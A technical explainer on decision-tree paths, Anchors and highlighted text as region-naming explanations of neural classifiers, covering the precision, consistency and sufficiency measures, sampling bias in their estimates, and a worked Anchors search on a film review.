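# Explanations that name a region of input space: decision trees, anchors and highlighted text as accounts of neural classifiers

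## What does it mean for an explanation to name a region of inputs?

A scoped rule explains a classifier's decision by giving a condition on the input that anyone can check, such as "the review contains the word *superb*". The rule implies that other inputs meeting the condition get the same label. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) classify three existing kinds of explanation as "explicitly scoped rules": paths through decision trees, if-then rules called anchors, and highlighted text. Researchers use all three to explain neural networks, which compute their answers from so many learned weights that nobody can find the reasons for a decision just by reading them.

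### The decision function

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Its decision function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ maps each possible input in the set $\mathcal{X}$ to a label in the set $\mathcal{Y}$. For a program that sorts film reviews by sentiment, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every text that anyone could submit, most of which nobody has written, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains two labels, positive and negative. The function specifies only which label each text gets, not how the program computes it, so two programs that give the same label to every possible text have the same decision function even if they work differently inside.

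A global explanation describes the model as a whole, and a local explanation accounts for a single prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, treats this division as standard and adds a level in between for explanations of one output class. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a person can understand a small decision tree as a whole, which makes the tree a global explanation of itself. A large tree is too much to take in, but the path that one input follows through it may still be short enough to serve as a local explanation.

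Scoped rules usually count as local because each one starts from a particular prediction by the classifier. But a rule's condition nearly always holds for other inputs too, and the rule predicts the classifier's output for all of them.

### One review, three rules

Suppose a neural sentiment classifier has labelled 5,000 film reviews positive and 5,000 negative. One of the reviews it labelled positive reads, "The photography is superb and the ending is not bad either." Why did the classifier label this review positive?

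One way to explain a classifier is to train a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to copy its labels. For example, a review that contains "superb" but not "wasted" might reach an end point, or leaf, marked positive. The explanation is the list of answers along the path to that leaf. Every possible review ends up in exactly one leaf, so the tree's paths divide the input space into regions that do not overlap.

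An anchor is a self-contained rule for a single prediction, such as "if the review contains 'superb', the label is positive". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method, which finds these rules by running the classifier on altered copies of the input. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". Anchors for different reviews can overlap, and a collection of anchors may leave many reviews without any rule.

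The third option is to print the review with "superb" highlighted. This display contains no explicit rule, but Dasgupta and colleagues interpret it as one that applies to any other input with the same values for the highlighted features. Under this interpretation, the highlighted word and the anchor name the same set of reviews. Other interpretations are possible, and they require different tests.

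### Region, coverage and precision

Write $\pi$ for the rule and $x$ for the explained input. The region of the rule is the set of all inputs that satisfy its condition:

$$S_\pi = \{x' \in \mathcal{X} : x' \text{ satisfies } \pi\}.$$

The explained input always lies in the region. The rule is "explicitly scoped" because a person can tell whether any other input also lies there.

Two numbers describe how a region relates to a classifier. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define both as probabilities under a distribution of inputs, here called $\mu$:

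$$\text{coverage}(\pi) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}(x' \in S_\pi)$$

$$\text{precision}(\pi, x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid x' \in S_\pi\big)$$

Coverage is the chance that a random input falls in the region. Precision is the chance that an input from the region gets the same label as the input being explained. Let $\mu$ be a random draw from the 10,000 reviews. Suppose 200 of them contain "superb" and the classifier labels 190 of those positive. Coverage is then 200/10,000, or 2%, and precision is 190/200, or 95%.

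Precision measures how often the classifier's labels agree with the rule, not whether those labels are correct. The ten remaining reviews count against the rule because the classifier labelled them negative, whether or not the reviewers liked the films. The 95% also has to be compared with a baseline, which here is the half of all reviews that the classifier labels positive. Knowing that a review contains "superb" therefore raises the probability of a positive label from 50% to 95%. If the classifier labelled 95% of all reviews positive, the same precision would be uninformative. The rule is a nearly sufficient condition for a positive label but far from a necessary one, since it accounts for only 190 of the 5,000 positive labels, under 4%.

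Both numbers depend on $\mu$. Dasgupta and colleagues intend $\mu$ to be the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. Ribeiro and colleagues instead draw altered copies of the explained input from what they call a perturbation distribution. A rule's precision can be quite different under the two distributions.

Adding a condition shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged, so coverage cannot rise, but precision can rise or fall. Suppose eight of the 200 "superb" reviews also contain "wasted", as in "a superb cast, wasted", and the classifier labels seven of those eight negative. The tree path excludes all eight, so its region contains 192 reviews, 189 of which the classifier labels positive. The table compares this path with the single-word rule and two extreme cases.

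| Condition | Reviews in region | Labelled positive | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is identical to the explained review | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Contains "superb" but not "wasted" | 192 | 189 | 1.92% | 98.4% |
| Contains "superb" | 200 | 190 | 2% | 95% |
| No condition at all | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 50% |

The top and bottom rows show two extremes, and neither is useful as an explanation. A region that holds only the explained review has perfect precision because the review has the same label as itself. Günther and colleagues give an even simpler example, an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction, and remark that it is perfectly faithful and obviously useless. Real methods can come close to this. In a test on film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues included an explainer that highlights every word, and no two test reviews received the same explanation, so there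 was nothing to compare. A rule with no conditions applies to every review, and its precision is the share of all reviews that have the explained label. The anchor search starts from this empty rule and adds conditions until the estimated precision is high enough. Ribeiro and colleagues require 95% in their examples, and among the rules that meet this threshold they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

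### Scores that come without a region

The best-known local explanations are lists of scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a review by deleting words at random, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. A word's SHAP score is the average change in the classifier's expected output when that word becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the words could be revealed. The scores $\phi_i$ and a baseline $\phi_0$ add up to the output, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$, where $f$ is now the classifier's numerical output rather than its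 label and $\phi_0$ is the output expected when nothing about the review is known. If the classifier gives the example review a 0.93 probability of being positive and $\phi_0$ is 0.50, SHAP might assign 0.31 to "superb" and a total of 0.12 to the other words.

The 0.31 for "superb" in that list applies to one review, and the list gives no condition for carrying it over to another. Ribeiro and colleagues, three of whom had written the LIME paper, criticized LIME for this. LIME gave "not" a positive score in one sentence, and a reader who applied that score to a second sentence, where the network's anchor was "not good", would have got the direction of the effect wrong. LIME gives nearby inputs more weight, but the weights fade with distance, so there is no boundary where the explanation stops applying.

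In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attribution scores have meaning only relative to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as a word's absence and which altered inputs count as local. A scoped rule's precision also depends on a choice of distribution, but the region it names does not. For example, whether a review contains "superb" is the same under any distribution.

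In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) show a way to close this gap. They take a local model of the LIME type and search for a box around the explained input, with a lower and an upper bound on every feature, such that the local model stays within a set tolerance of the original across almost all of the box (for instance, over 99% of its volume, with 99% confidence). They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to find even roughly the largest such box grows exponentially with the number of features, so their algorithm looks for a large box without guaranteeing that it is close to the largest.

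### Matching the outputs and matching the process

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it is accurate about the model, but they differ on which aspect of the model it must match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two senses. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal mechanisms.

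Precision belongs to the outputs sense because its formula contains $f$ and nothing about how the network computes $f$. Two networks with the same decision function therefore give every rule the same precision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also work with outputs when they ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. The explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's accuracy without them and perfect prediction. The choice of behavioural measure also matters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

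Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) start from the process sense in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they insist on distinguishing this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. "Superb" is a highly plausible reason for calling a review positive, but that is no evidence that the network used it. An implausible reason can also be the right one. The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, apparently using words like "Posting". That word has nothing to do with either subject, but it appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

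Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of whether an explanation describes a model's process rest on unstated assumptions. One of these, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, connects the two senses. If it were true, checking outputs would be enough. One direction does hold, since models that give different outputs cannot be carrying out the same computation. In the running example, the ten negative reviews containing "superb" therefore prove that the network is not simply applying the rule.

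Networks that behave the same way can use different processes. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to detect whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Some sort the list and check the result, others count to find duplicates, and all of them are at least 96% accurate. These networks were designed to differ, but training can also produce such differences unintentionally. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) documents networks that learned to add numbers on a clock face by two qualitatively different algorithms, depending on details such as the width of the network. Even for one network, it can be hard to identify a single process. In the very small networks of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits reproduced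 the same behaviour, and several algorithms fitted the same network.

Jacovi and Goldberg called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and asked for faithfulness to be judged by degree, including how it varies across the input space. Someone could then trust an explanation method in one neighbourhood and not in another. A scoped rule at least has a suitable form for this, because it specifies the neighbourhood where it applies.

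The rule "contains *superb*, therefore positive" raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Is the rule true of the network throughout its region, which includes both the 200 reviews at hand and every untried text containing the word? Does it show what the network relies on, or does "superb" merely appear in reviews that the network labels positive for some other reason, such as a "10/10" in the last line? What, if anything, can a reader infer from the rule about the 9,800 reviews without the word?

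## How is the faithfulness of such a rule measured?

Precision scores a single rule, but an explanation method chooses a rule for every input from many possible ones. To score the whole method, Dasgupta and colleagues describe it with the classifier $f$ and an explanation function $e: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{E}$, which assigns each input one explanation from a set $\mathcal{E}$. If the method involves chance, they fix its random seed so that each input still has exactly one explanation.

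### Consistency and sufficiency

Suppose a highlighter marks one word in each film review. Of the 200 reviews that contain "superb", it marks that word in 120 and a different word in the other 80. So "superb" is the explanation given for 120 reviews, but it applies to all 200. Dasgupta and colleagues define one measure of faithfulness for the 120 reviews and another for the 200.

Local consistency is the probability that an input with the same explanation as $x$ also has the same label as $x$:

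$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

Local sufficiency is the probability that an input to which the explanation of $x$ applies has the same label as $x$, whatever explanation that input received:

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid x' \in S_{e(x)}\big)$$

For a scoped rule, local sufficiency is the rule's precision.

The classifier gave a positive label to 118 of the 120 reviews with "superb" highlighted, and to 190 of the 200 that contain the word. For a positive review with "superb" highlighted, consistency is therefore 118/120, or 98.3%, and sufficiency is 190/200, or 95%. The two differ because 80 reviews contain "superb" but have another word highlighted, and the classifier labelled eight of those negative. Someone who reads "superb" as a sign of a positive label will be wrong about all ten negative reviews that contain it, and sufficiency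 takes all ten into account, while consistency includes only two.

Both scores depend on the label of the review being explained. For the two negative reviews with "superb" highlighted, consistency is 2/120 and sufficiency is 10/200. The global versions, $m^c$ and $m^s$, average the local scores over inputs drawn from $\mu$. Over these 120 reviews, average consistency is 96.7% and average sufficiency is 93.5%.

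Consistency can also be lower than sufficiency. If the highlighter had marked "superb" in only 20 reviews, including all ten negative ones, a positive review in that group would have a consistency of 50%, but its sufficiency would still be 95%.

"Sufficiency" has another meaning in research on highlighted text. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that in the ERASER benchmark it is the change in a model's confidence when the model sees only the highlighted words. A low value is good there, and the calculation uses no other reviews.

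### Trees, anchors and highlights

The leaves of a decision tree do not overlap, so the inputs that receive a path as their explanation are the same ones that satisfy it, and consistency equals sufficiency. To find their value, take a leaf $\pi$ in which a share $p_y$ of the inputs has label $y$ from the classifier. Two inputs drawn from the leaf both have label $y$ with probability $p_y^2$, so they agree with probability $\sum_y p_y^2$. The chance that they disagree, $1 - \sum_y p_y^2$, is the leaf's Gini index. Weighting each leaf by the share of inputs that reach it, $\mu(C_\pi)$, gives

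$$m^c = m^s = 1 - \sum_{\pi} \mu(C_\pi)\,\text{Gini}(\pi).$$

In the leaf for reviews that contain "superb" but not "wasted", the classifier labels 189 of 192 reviews positive. The leaf's Gini index is 3.1%, and its average score is 96.9%. Its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the classifier agree, is slightly higher at 98.4%.

Because anchors can overlap, global sufficiency and consistency can differ. Global sufficiency is the average precision of the anchors, taken over the inputs they explain. This precision is measured under $\mu$, whereas the Anchors search measures it under a perturbation distribution, so anchors that all passed a 95% threshold in the search could still score well below 95%. Consistency compares only inputs that received the same anchor, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that it has no immediate relation to precision. The same results apply to highlights,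 which Dasgupta and colleagues treat as anchors.

Sufficiency is undefined for lists of scores, because they name no region, but consistency can still be measured. SHAP scores and the baseline add up to the classifier's output, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output and therefore the same label. SHAP is thus perfectly consistent, but only because anyone can recover the answer by adding up the explanation. LIME does not guarantee consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues ran it on a classifier whose label depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) have opposite labels, but LIME gave both the same explanation, with a score of 0.44 for the second number and nothing for the first.

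We can convert some explanations into scoped rules. A counterfactual explanation presents the input nearest to the explained one that has a different label. This implies that every closer input has the same label as the explained input. These closer inputs form a ball around the explained input, and we can measure the ball's sufficiency as we would for any other region.

### Guessing the label from the explanation

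Consistency is also the accuracy of a player who guesses an input's label from its explanation alone. This player, called the Gibbs decoder, guesses each label with probability equal to its frequency among inputs with that explanation. Shown "superb", the player guesses "positive" with probability 118/120 and is right with probability $(118/120)^2 + (2/120)^2$, or 96.7%. The player's accuracy over all explanations equals global consistency.

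A player who always names the commonest label does better and is right 98.3% of the time for "superb". Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the better player's error $E_O$ and the Gibbs decoder's error $E_G$ are never far apart:

$$E_O \le E_G \le 2E_O.$$

To prove both inequalities for one explanation, let $p_1$ be the share of the most common label. The better player's error is $1 - p_1$, and the Gibbs decoder's error is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. Since no share exceeds $p_1$, the sum $\sum_j p_j^2$ is at most $p_1$, which gives the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand inequality, the Gibbs error equals $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$. The first term is at most $1-p_1$, and the others together are at most $\sum_{j>1} p_j = 1-p_1$, so the Gibbs error is at most $2(1-p_1)$.

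In the guessing game with two labels, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ is never below one half, so even explanations assigned at random have a true global consistency of at least 50%. With $k$ labels the minimum is $1/k$. Several published scores are below this minimum, so those estimates are wrong, whatever the quality of the explanations.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

Nobody can run a classifier on every possible input, so Dasgupta and colleagues estimate the global scores from $n$ inputs drawn from $\mu$. For each sampled input, they look for others that match its explanation $\pi$. A match is an input that received $\pi$ when they estimate consistency, and one that satisfies $\pi$ when they estimate sufficiency. Let $N_\pi$ be the number of sampled inputs that match, including the original, and $N_{\pi,y}$ the number of those with label $y$. The estimate is

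$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(N_{e(x_i)} > 1\big)\,\frac{N_{e(x_i),\,f(x_i)} - 1}{N_{e(x_i)} - 1}.$$

Subtracting 1 removes the input itself, which always agrees with itself. In the running example, a positive review with "superb" highlighted adds 117/119 to the sum for consistency and 189/199 for sufficiency. The factor $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if at least one other input matches and 0 otherwise. An input whose explanation matches no other input therefore scores 0, the same as if the explanation had failed, even though the sample contains no evidence for or against it.

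For this reason the estimate is too low on average. The size of the error depends on the share of inputs that receive each explanation, $p(\pi)$, and the share that match it, $q(\pi)$. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{M} - m)^2\big] \le \frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Big)^2,$$

where $m$ is the true score and the $e$ in the exponent is the usual constant, 2.718. The term $4/n$ covers random variation between samples. The sum covers the bias, because $e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}$ is an upper bound on the chance that none of the other $n-1$ inputs matches $\pi$. For consistency, $q(\pi)$ equals $p(\pi)$. For sufficiency it is often larger, so a sample can test a broad rule even if the method rarely gives it.

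Each term of the sum is at most about $0.37/(n-1)$, whatever the value of $p(\pi)$. With $K$ different explanations the bias is therefore at most about $0.37K/(n-1)$, so a method with twice as many explanations may need twice as many inputs. For 2,048 explanations, about 7,500 inputs keep the bias below 0.1. Dasgupta and colleagues give a more cautious condition, which guarantees a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ if $n \ge K \cdot \frac{12}{\epsilon}\log\frac{3}{\epsilon}$. For the same 2,048 explanations and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this requires 14 million inputs, which makes the condition a poor guide to how many inputs a test will need in practice.

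Checking one rule is a smaller task. The number of matching inputs required grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is now the acceptable error in the score, and does not depend on how many other rules exist. But finding those inputs by drawing reviews at random and discarding the ones outside the region takes, on average, 50 draws per match for a rule with 2% coverage and 10,000 for a rule with 0.01% coverage.

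### Explanations that never repeat

When there are too many different explanations, no finite sample is large enough to measure an explainer's consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by constructing two explainers for a classifier that labels half of an infinite set of inputs positive and half negative. One gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The other pairs each positive input with a negative one and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite sample has zero probability of containing both members of any pair, so every sampled input has a different explanation under either explainer, and the sample can't be used to distinguish them.

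The proof assumes that an explanation applies only to inputs that received it, which makes sufficiency equal to consistency. A scoped rule can be easier to check, because even if only one review in a sample has the explanation "superb", the other reviews that contain the word still test the rule's sufficiency. This advantage disappears when a rule is so narrow that no other input in the sample satisfies it. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, proves related lower bounds for outside auditors.

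One remedy is to merge similar explanations. SHAP's consistency is 1 by construction, but its estimated consistency is only 0.02 on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, because almost no two people have identical scores. When Dasgupta and colleagues rounded each score down to one decimal place, the estimate rose to 0.95. When they kept only the ranking of the features, it was 0.15. The best way to merge varied by dataset. On a chess dataset, rounding to one decimal place left the estimate at 0.0, while keeping only the signs of the scores gave 0.33. Merging also changes what is being measured. Two inputs with the same rounded scores can have different outputs, so consistency is no longer guaranteed to be 1.

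### Four highlighters on film reviews

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator on a sentiment dataset of 10,433 film reviews. They trained a linear model on 80% of the reviews, using only which words each review contains, and compared four highlighters on the rest. Top Coefficient marks the word with the largest weight in the model, Anchors marks the words of an anchor, First Word marks the first word, and All Words marks every word. The table shows averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

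| Highlighter | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe uniqueness as the fraction of reviews with a unique explanation. The numbers fit better if uniqueness is the number of different explanations divided by the number of reviews. An unrepeated explanation adds 0 to the consistency estimate, so Top Coefficient could not have scored 0.69 if half of the reviews had unrepeated explanations.

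The ranking is as expected, since Top Coefficient uses full knowledge of the model, Anchors can only query it, and First Word ignores it. The values are harder to interpret. First Word's consistency of 0.37 is below the floor of 0.5 for two labels, so unrepeated first words, which score 0, must have lowered it. Unrepeated explanations also lower the scores of Top Coefficient and Anchors by an unknown amount. All Words scored 0 on every review because none of its explanations repeated, even though its true consistency and sufficiency are both 1, since this model always gives reviews with the same words the same label.

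Dasgupta and colleagues tested how fast the bias shrinks by using each decision tree as both classifier and explainer, so that its true score was 1. On the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, very few records were enough for an accurate estimate with a tree of 64 leaves. With a tree of 2,048 leaves, it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 0.9.

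### One man's income, two anchors

One record in the Adult dataset shows how the two measures can give different results. It describes a 38-year-old married man with a high-school education who works 50 hours a week in farming or fishing. The classifier, a set of gradient boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs are added together), predicted that he earned at most $50,000. Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchors to find a rule for this prediction, once with a precision threshold of 0.5 and again with 0.95.

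| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | education level at most 9 | education level at most 9, no capital gains, and census weight at most 116,736 |
| Test records that received the rule | 2,364 | 53 |
| Of these, predicted at most $50,000 | 2,364 | 53 |
| Test records that satisfy the rule | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, predicted at most $50,000 | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Consistency | 100% | 100% |
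| Sufficiency | 94.8% | 97.9% |

Both rules have perfect consistency, and both have exceptions. The shorter rule fails for 389 people, but consistency does not count them because they all received other anchors. The stricter threshold raised sufficiency by three percentage points and shrank the region by more than three quarters. Only 53 people received the resulting rule as their explanation, compared with 2,364 for the shorter one. Across six datasets, Anchors also produced more distinct rules as the threshold rose, and estimated sufficiency increased while estimated consistency fell. At least part of that fall could be bias, because more anchors appeared only once.

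### A different population, a different winner

Both measures depend on $\mu$, so an explainer's score can change when neither the explainer nor the classifier does. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a program that recognizes animals. Its explanations can safely ignore marsupials if people use the program in North America, but not if they use it in Australia.

They tested this by splitting the Adult test records into two populations. A record with an income of at most $50,000 went into the first population with probability 0.75, and a record with a higher income did so with probability 0.25. About 90% of the first population therefore had the lower income, and the second was almost balanced. They compared Anchors, SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method, merging similar explanations for the last three. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population, at 0.934, and SHAP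 had the highest in the second, at 0.885.

These two scores have different chance baselines. If 90% of a population has one label, two people picked at random share a label 82% of the time, compared with 50% in a balanced population. SHAP's 0.885 is therefore further above chance than Anchors' 0.934. Dasgupta and colleagues call the exact values "of only secondary importance" and recommend using the measures to compare explainers on the population where people will use them.

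### Scores for neural networks

These experiments explained a linear model, decision trees, gradient boosted trees and, in an appendix, a nearest-neighbour method, but no neural networks. The definitions use only inputs, labels and explanations, so they apply unchanged to neural networks, though the numerical results may differ.

*DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) applied both measures to a transformer that estimates how much a treatment would help a particular person. The transformer outputs a number, so they sorted its outputs into equal-sized ranges and treated each range as a label. On six datasets, the estimated consistency of Anchors was between 0.000 and 0.293. Lore, another method that produces if-then rules, scored 0.000 on all six. Wu and colleagues concluded that explanations added to a finished model are rarely faithful.

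Their evidence for that is weak. They describe the estimator as unbiased, but it gives 0 to every explanation that does not repeat. True consistency cannot be 0 with a finite number of labels, so the zeros suggest that the rules rarely or never recurred. Lore's sufficiency score of 0.320 on a dataset of premature infants supports this reading. Sufficiency is the fairer test of such rules, but Anchors still scored low on it, between 0.002 and 0.391. Those low scores may partly reflect real unfaithfulness and partly rules that matched no other input, and the published results do not separate the two.

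Wu and colleagues' own system, DISCRET, is perfectly consistent by design. It uses neural networks to write a rule for each person, finds the training records that satisfy the rule, and predicts the average effect among them. The same rule always retrieves the same records, so it always leads to the same prediction. On the infant data, DISCRET's consistency was 1.00, but its sufficiency was 0.562, because another infant who satisfies the rule may get a different rule and a different prediction.

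Other researchers have applied the name "sufficiency" to explanations that don't name a region. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, included it among 20 metrics for saliency maps, which show how much each pixel mattered to an image classifier. A saliency map contains no condition that another image could satisfy, so Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, counts a map as applying to a second image if the two images' maps are close enough, by default within a distance of 0.6. This measure is closer to a tolerant form of consistency, and checking whether an explanation applies to a new image requires explaining that image too. Klein and colleagues also found that a method's rank depends heavily on the metric. For four of the 17 explanation methods they tested on images, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings would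 in only about 27% of cases.

A recent method of training language models is closer to the original measure. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model describes how it handles a class of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and separately responds to actual requests from that class. The training rewards agreement between the description and the responses. As with sufficiency, the test is whether a general statement predicts behaviour on particular inputs, but here the class of inputs is set by the question rather than the explanation.

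### Equal scores for different mechanisms

Dasgupta and colleagues write that explanations should reflect a classifier's "inner workings", but consistency and sufficiency, like precision, depend on the classifier only through its outputs. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) uses "faithfulness" only for agreement with the internal decision process and treats consistency as a separate property.

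The anchor for the 38-year-old man includes a condition on the census weight, a number that statisticians use to scale the survey up to the whole population and that tells them little about any one person's income. The rule's sufficiency is 97.9%, but that figure would be the same whether or not the boosted trees use the weight. Finding out would require changing the weight in a record, keeping everything else fixed and seeing whether the prediction changes. Collecting more records that satisfy the rule would not show whether the trees use the weight.

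## How does the Anchors method find its rules?

Anchors finds a rule by making altered copies of the explained input, running the classifier on them, and looking for a few conditions that keep the label the same while everything else changes. The method needs only the classifier's labels, not its weights, so it works on any classifier. But every number it reports is measured on the altered copies, which it makes differently for different kinds of data.

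### Altering the input

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values named in the rule and take all the others from a single random row of a validation set. The borrowed values occur together in real data, but they may not fit the values that were kept. For example, if the rule includes the relationship "husband" and the random row describes a woman, the copy describes a husband whose sex is female.

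For text, they keep the words in the rule and replace others at random with words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The resulting copies are mostly coherent sentences of the original length. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *A Sea of Words* that the released software uses a cruder method by default, which replaces each word outside the rule by the placeholder "UNK" with probability one half. For a classifier that counts only the words in its vocabulary, this has the same effect as deleting the replaced words.

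For images, the method divides the picture into patches, keeps the patches in the rule, and pastes another picture over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting images "quite unrealistic". In one example, an image network still classified the picture as a beagle with more than 90% confidence when parts of the dog appeared underwater, in the sky or with a human body.

### The constraint and the goal

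Write $D$ for the perturbation distribution and $\text{prec}_D(\pi)$ for the precision of a rule $\pi$ among altered copies drawn from $D$. The search can only estimate this number from a sample of copies, so Ribeiro and colleagues require that it reach the threshold $\tau$ with high confidence:

$$\Pr\big(\text{prec}_D(\pi) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The Anchors paper sets $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. Although $\tau$ and $1-\delta$ are both 95%, $\tau$ is a share of altered copies, while $1-\delta$ is the chance that random sampling has not misled the search. The goal is to find the rule with the largest coverage, also measured under $D$, among those that satisfy the constraint.

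There are too many possible rules to test them all. A review of 11 words has $2^{11}$, or 2,048, possible sets of words to keep. Reviews in a Yelp dataset that Lopardo and colleagues used average 133 words, and a review of that length has more than $10^{40}$ possible sets.

The search therefore builds a rule one condition at a time. It starts from the empty rule, tries adding each available condition, keeps the addition with the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule meets the constraint. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), worked this way and aimed for the shortest rule that was precise enough. Its weakness is that it can't undo a poor early choice.

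The 2018 version uses beam search, which keeps the ten best partial rules after each round and extends all of them. When several rules meet the constraint, it returns the one with the largest coverage. It can drop any partial rule whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor so far, because adding conditions never increases coverage.

### Deciding which candidate to test next

Each altered copy requires one run of the classifier, so the search should use few copies on poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler wants to find the best of several machines with unknown payout rates in as few pulls as possible. Here, each candidate rule is a machine, and each copy is a pull that pays out if the label stays the same. The procedure they use, KL-LUCB, comes from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann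 and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013).

Suppose that $n$ copies satisfy a candidate rule and a share $\hat{p}$ of them kept the label. KL-LUCB places the true precision between the smallest and largest values of $q$ for which

$$n \cdot \Big[\hat{p}\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{q} + (1-\hat{p})\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-q}\Big] \le \beta.$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q = \hat{p}$ and grows as $q$ moves away from $\hat{p}$. A larger $\beta$ gives more confidence but a wider interval, and more copies make the interval narrower. The interval is also narrower when $\hat{p}$ is close to 0 or 1, which helps here because anchors have precisions close to 1. The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, which lack this advantage.

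At each step, the procedure draws new copies for just two candidates, the one with the highest estimate (the leader) and the one with the highest upper bound among the rest (the rival). It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ above the leader's lower bound. The leader's true precision is then within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. In beam search, the same procedure picks the best ten candidates instead of the best one.

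### A search by hand

We make copies of the review "The photography is superb and the ending is not bad either" by deleting each word outside the rule with probability one half. Suppose the network labels a copy positive if it contains "superb", unless it also contains "bad" without "not", and labels all other copies negative. To simplify the arithmetic, we keep one rule at a time in the search and set $\beta$ to 3, about $\ln(1/0.05)$.

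In the first round there are 11 candidates, one for each word. The table shows a possible state of the search when sampling stops.

| Word kept | Copies | Positive | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 60 | 45 | 75% | 60% | 87% |
| not | 60 | 30 | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| bad | 20 | 5 | 25% | 7% | 52% |
| each of the other eight | 20 | 7 | 35% | 13% | 62% |

Among the other words, "not" has the highest upper bound, at 65%, which is five points above the lower bound for "superb". That is within the tolerance of ten points, so the search selects "superb". It has used 300 copies, whereas testing every word 60 times would have used 660. The upper bound for "superb" is below 95%, so the word is not an anchor by itself, and the search goes on to a second round.

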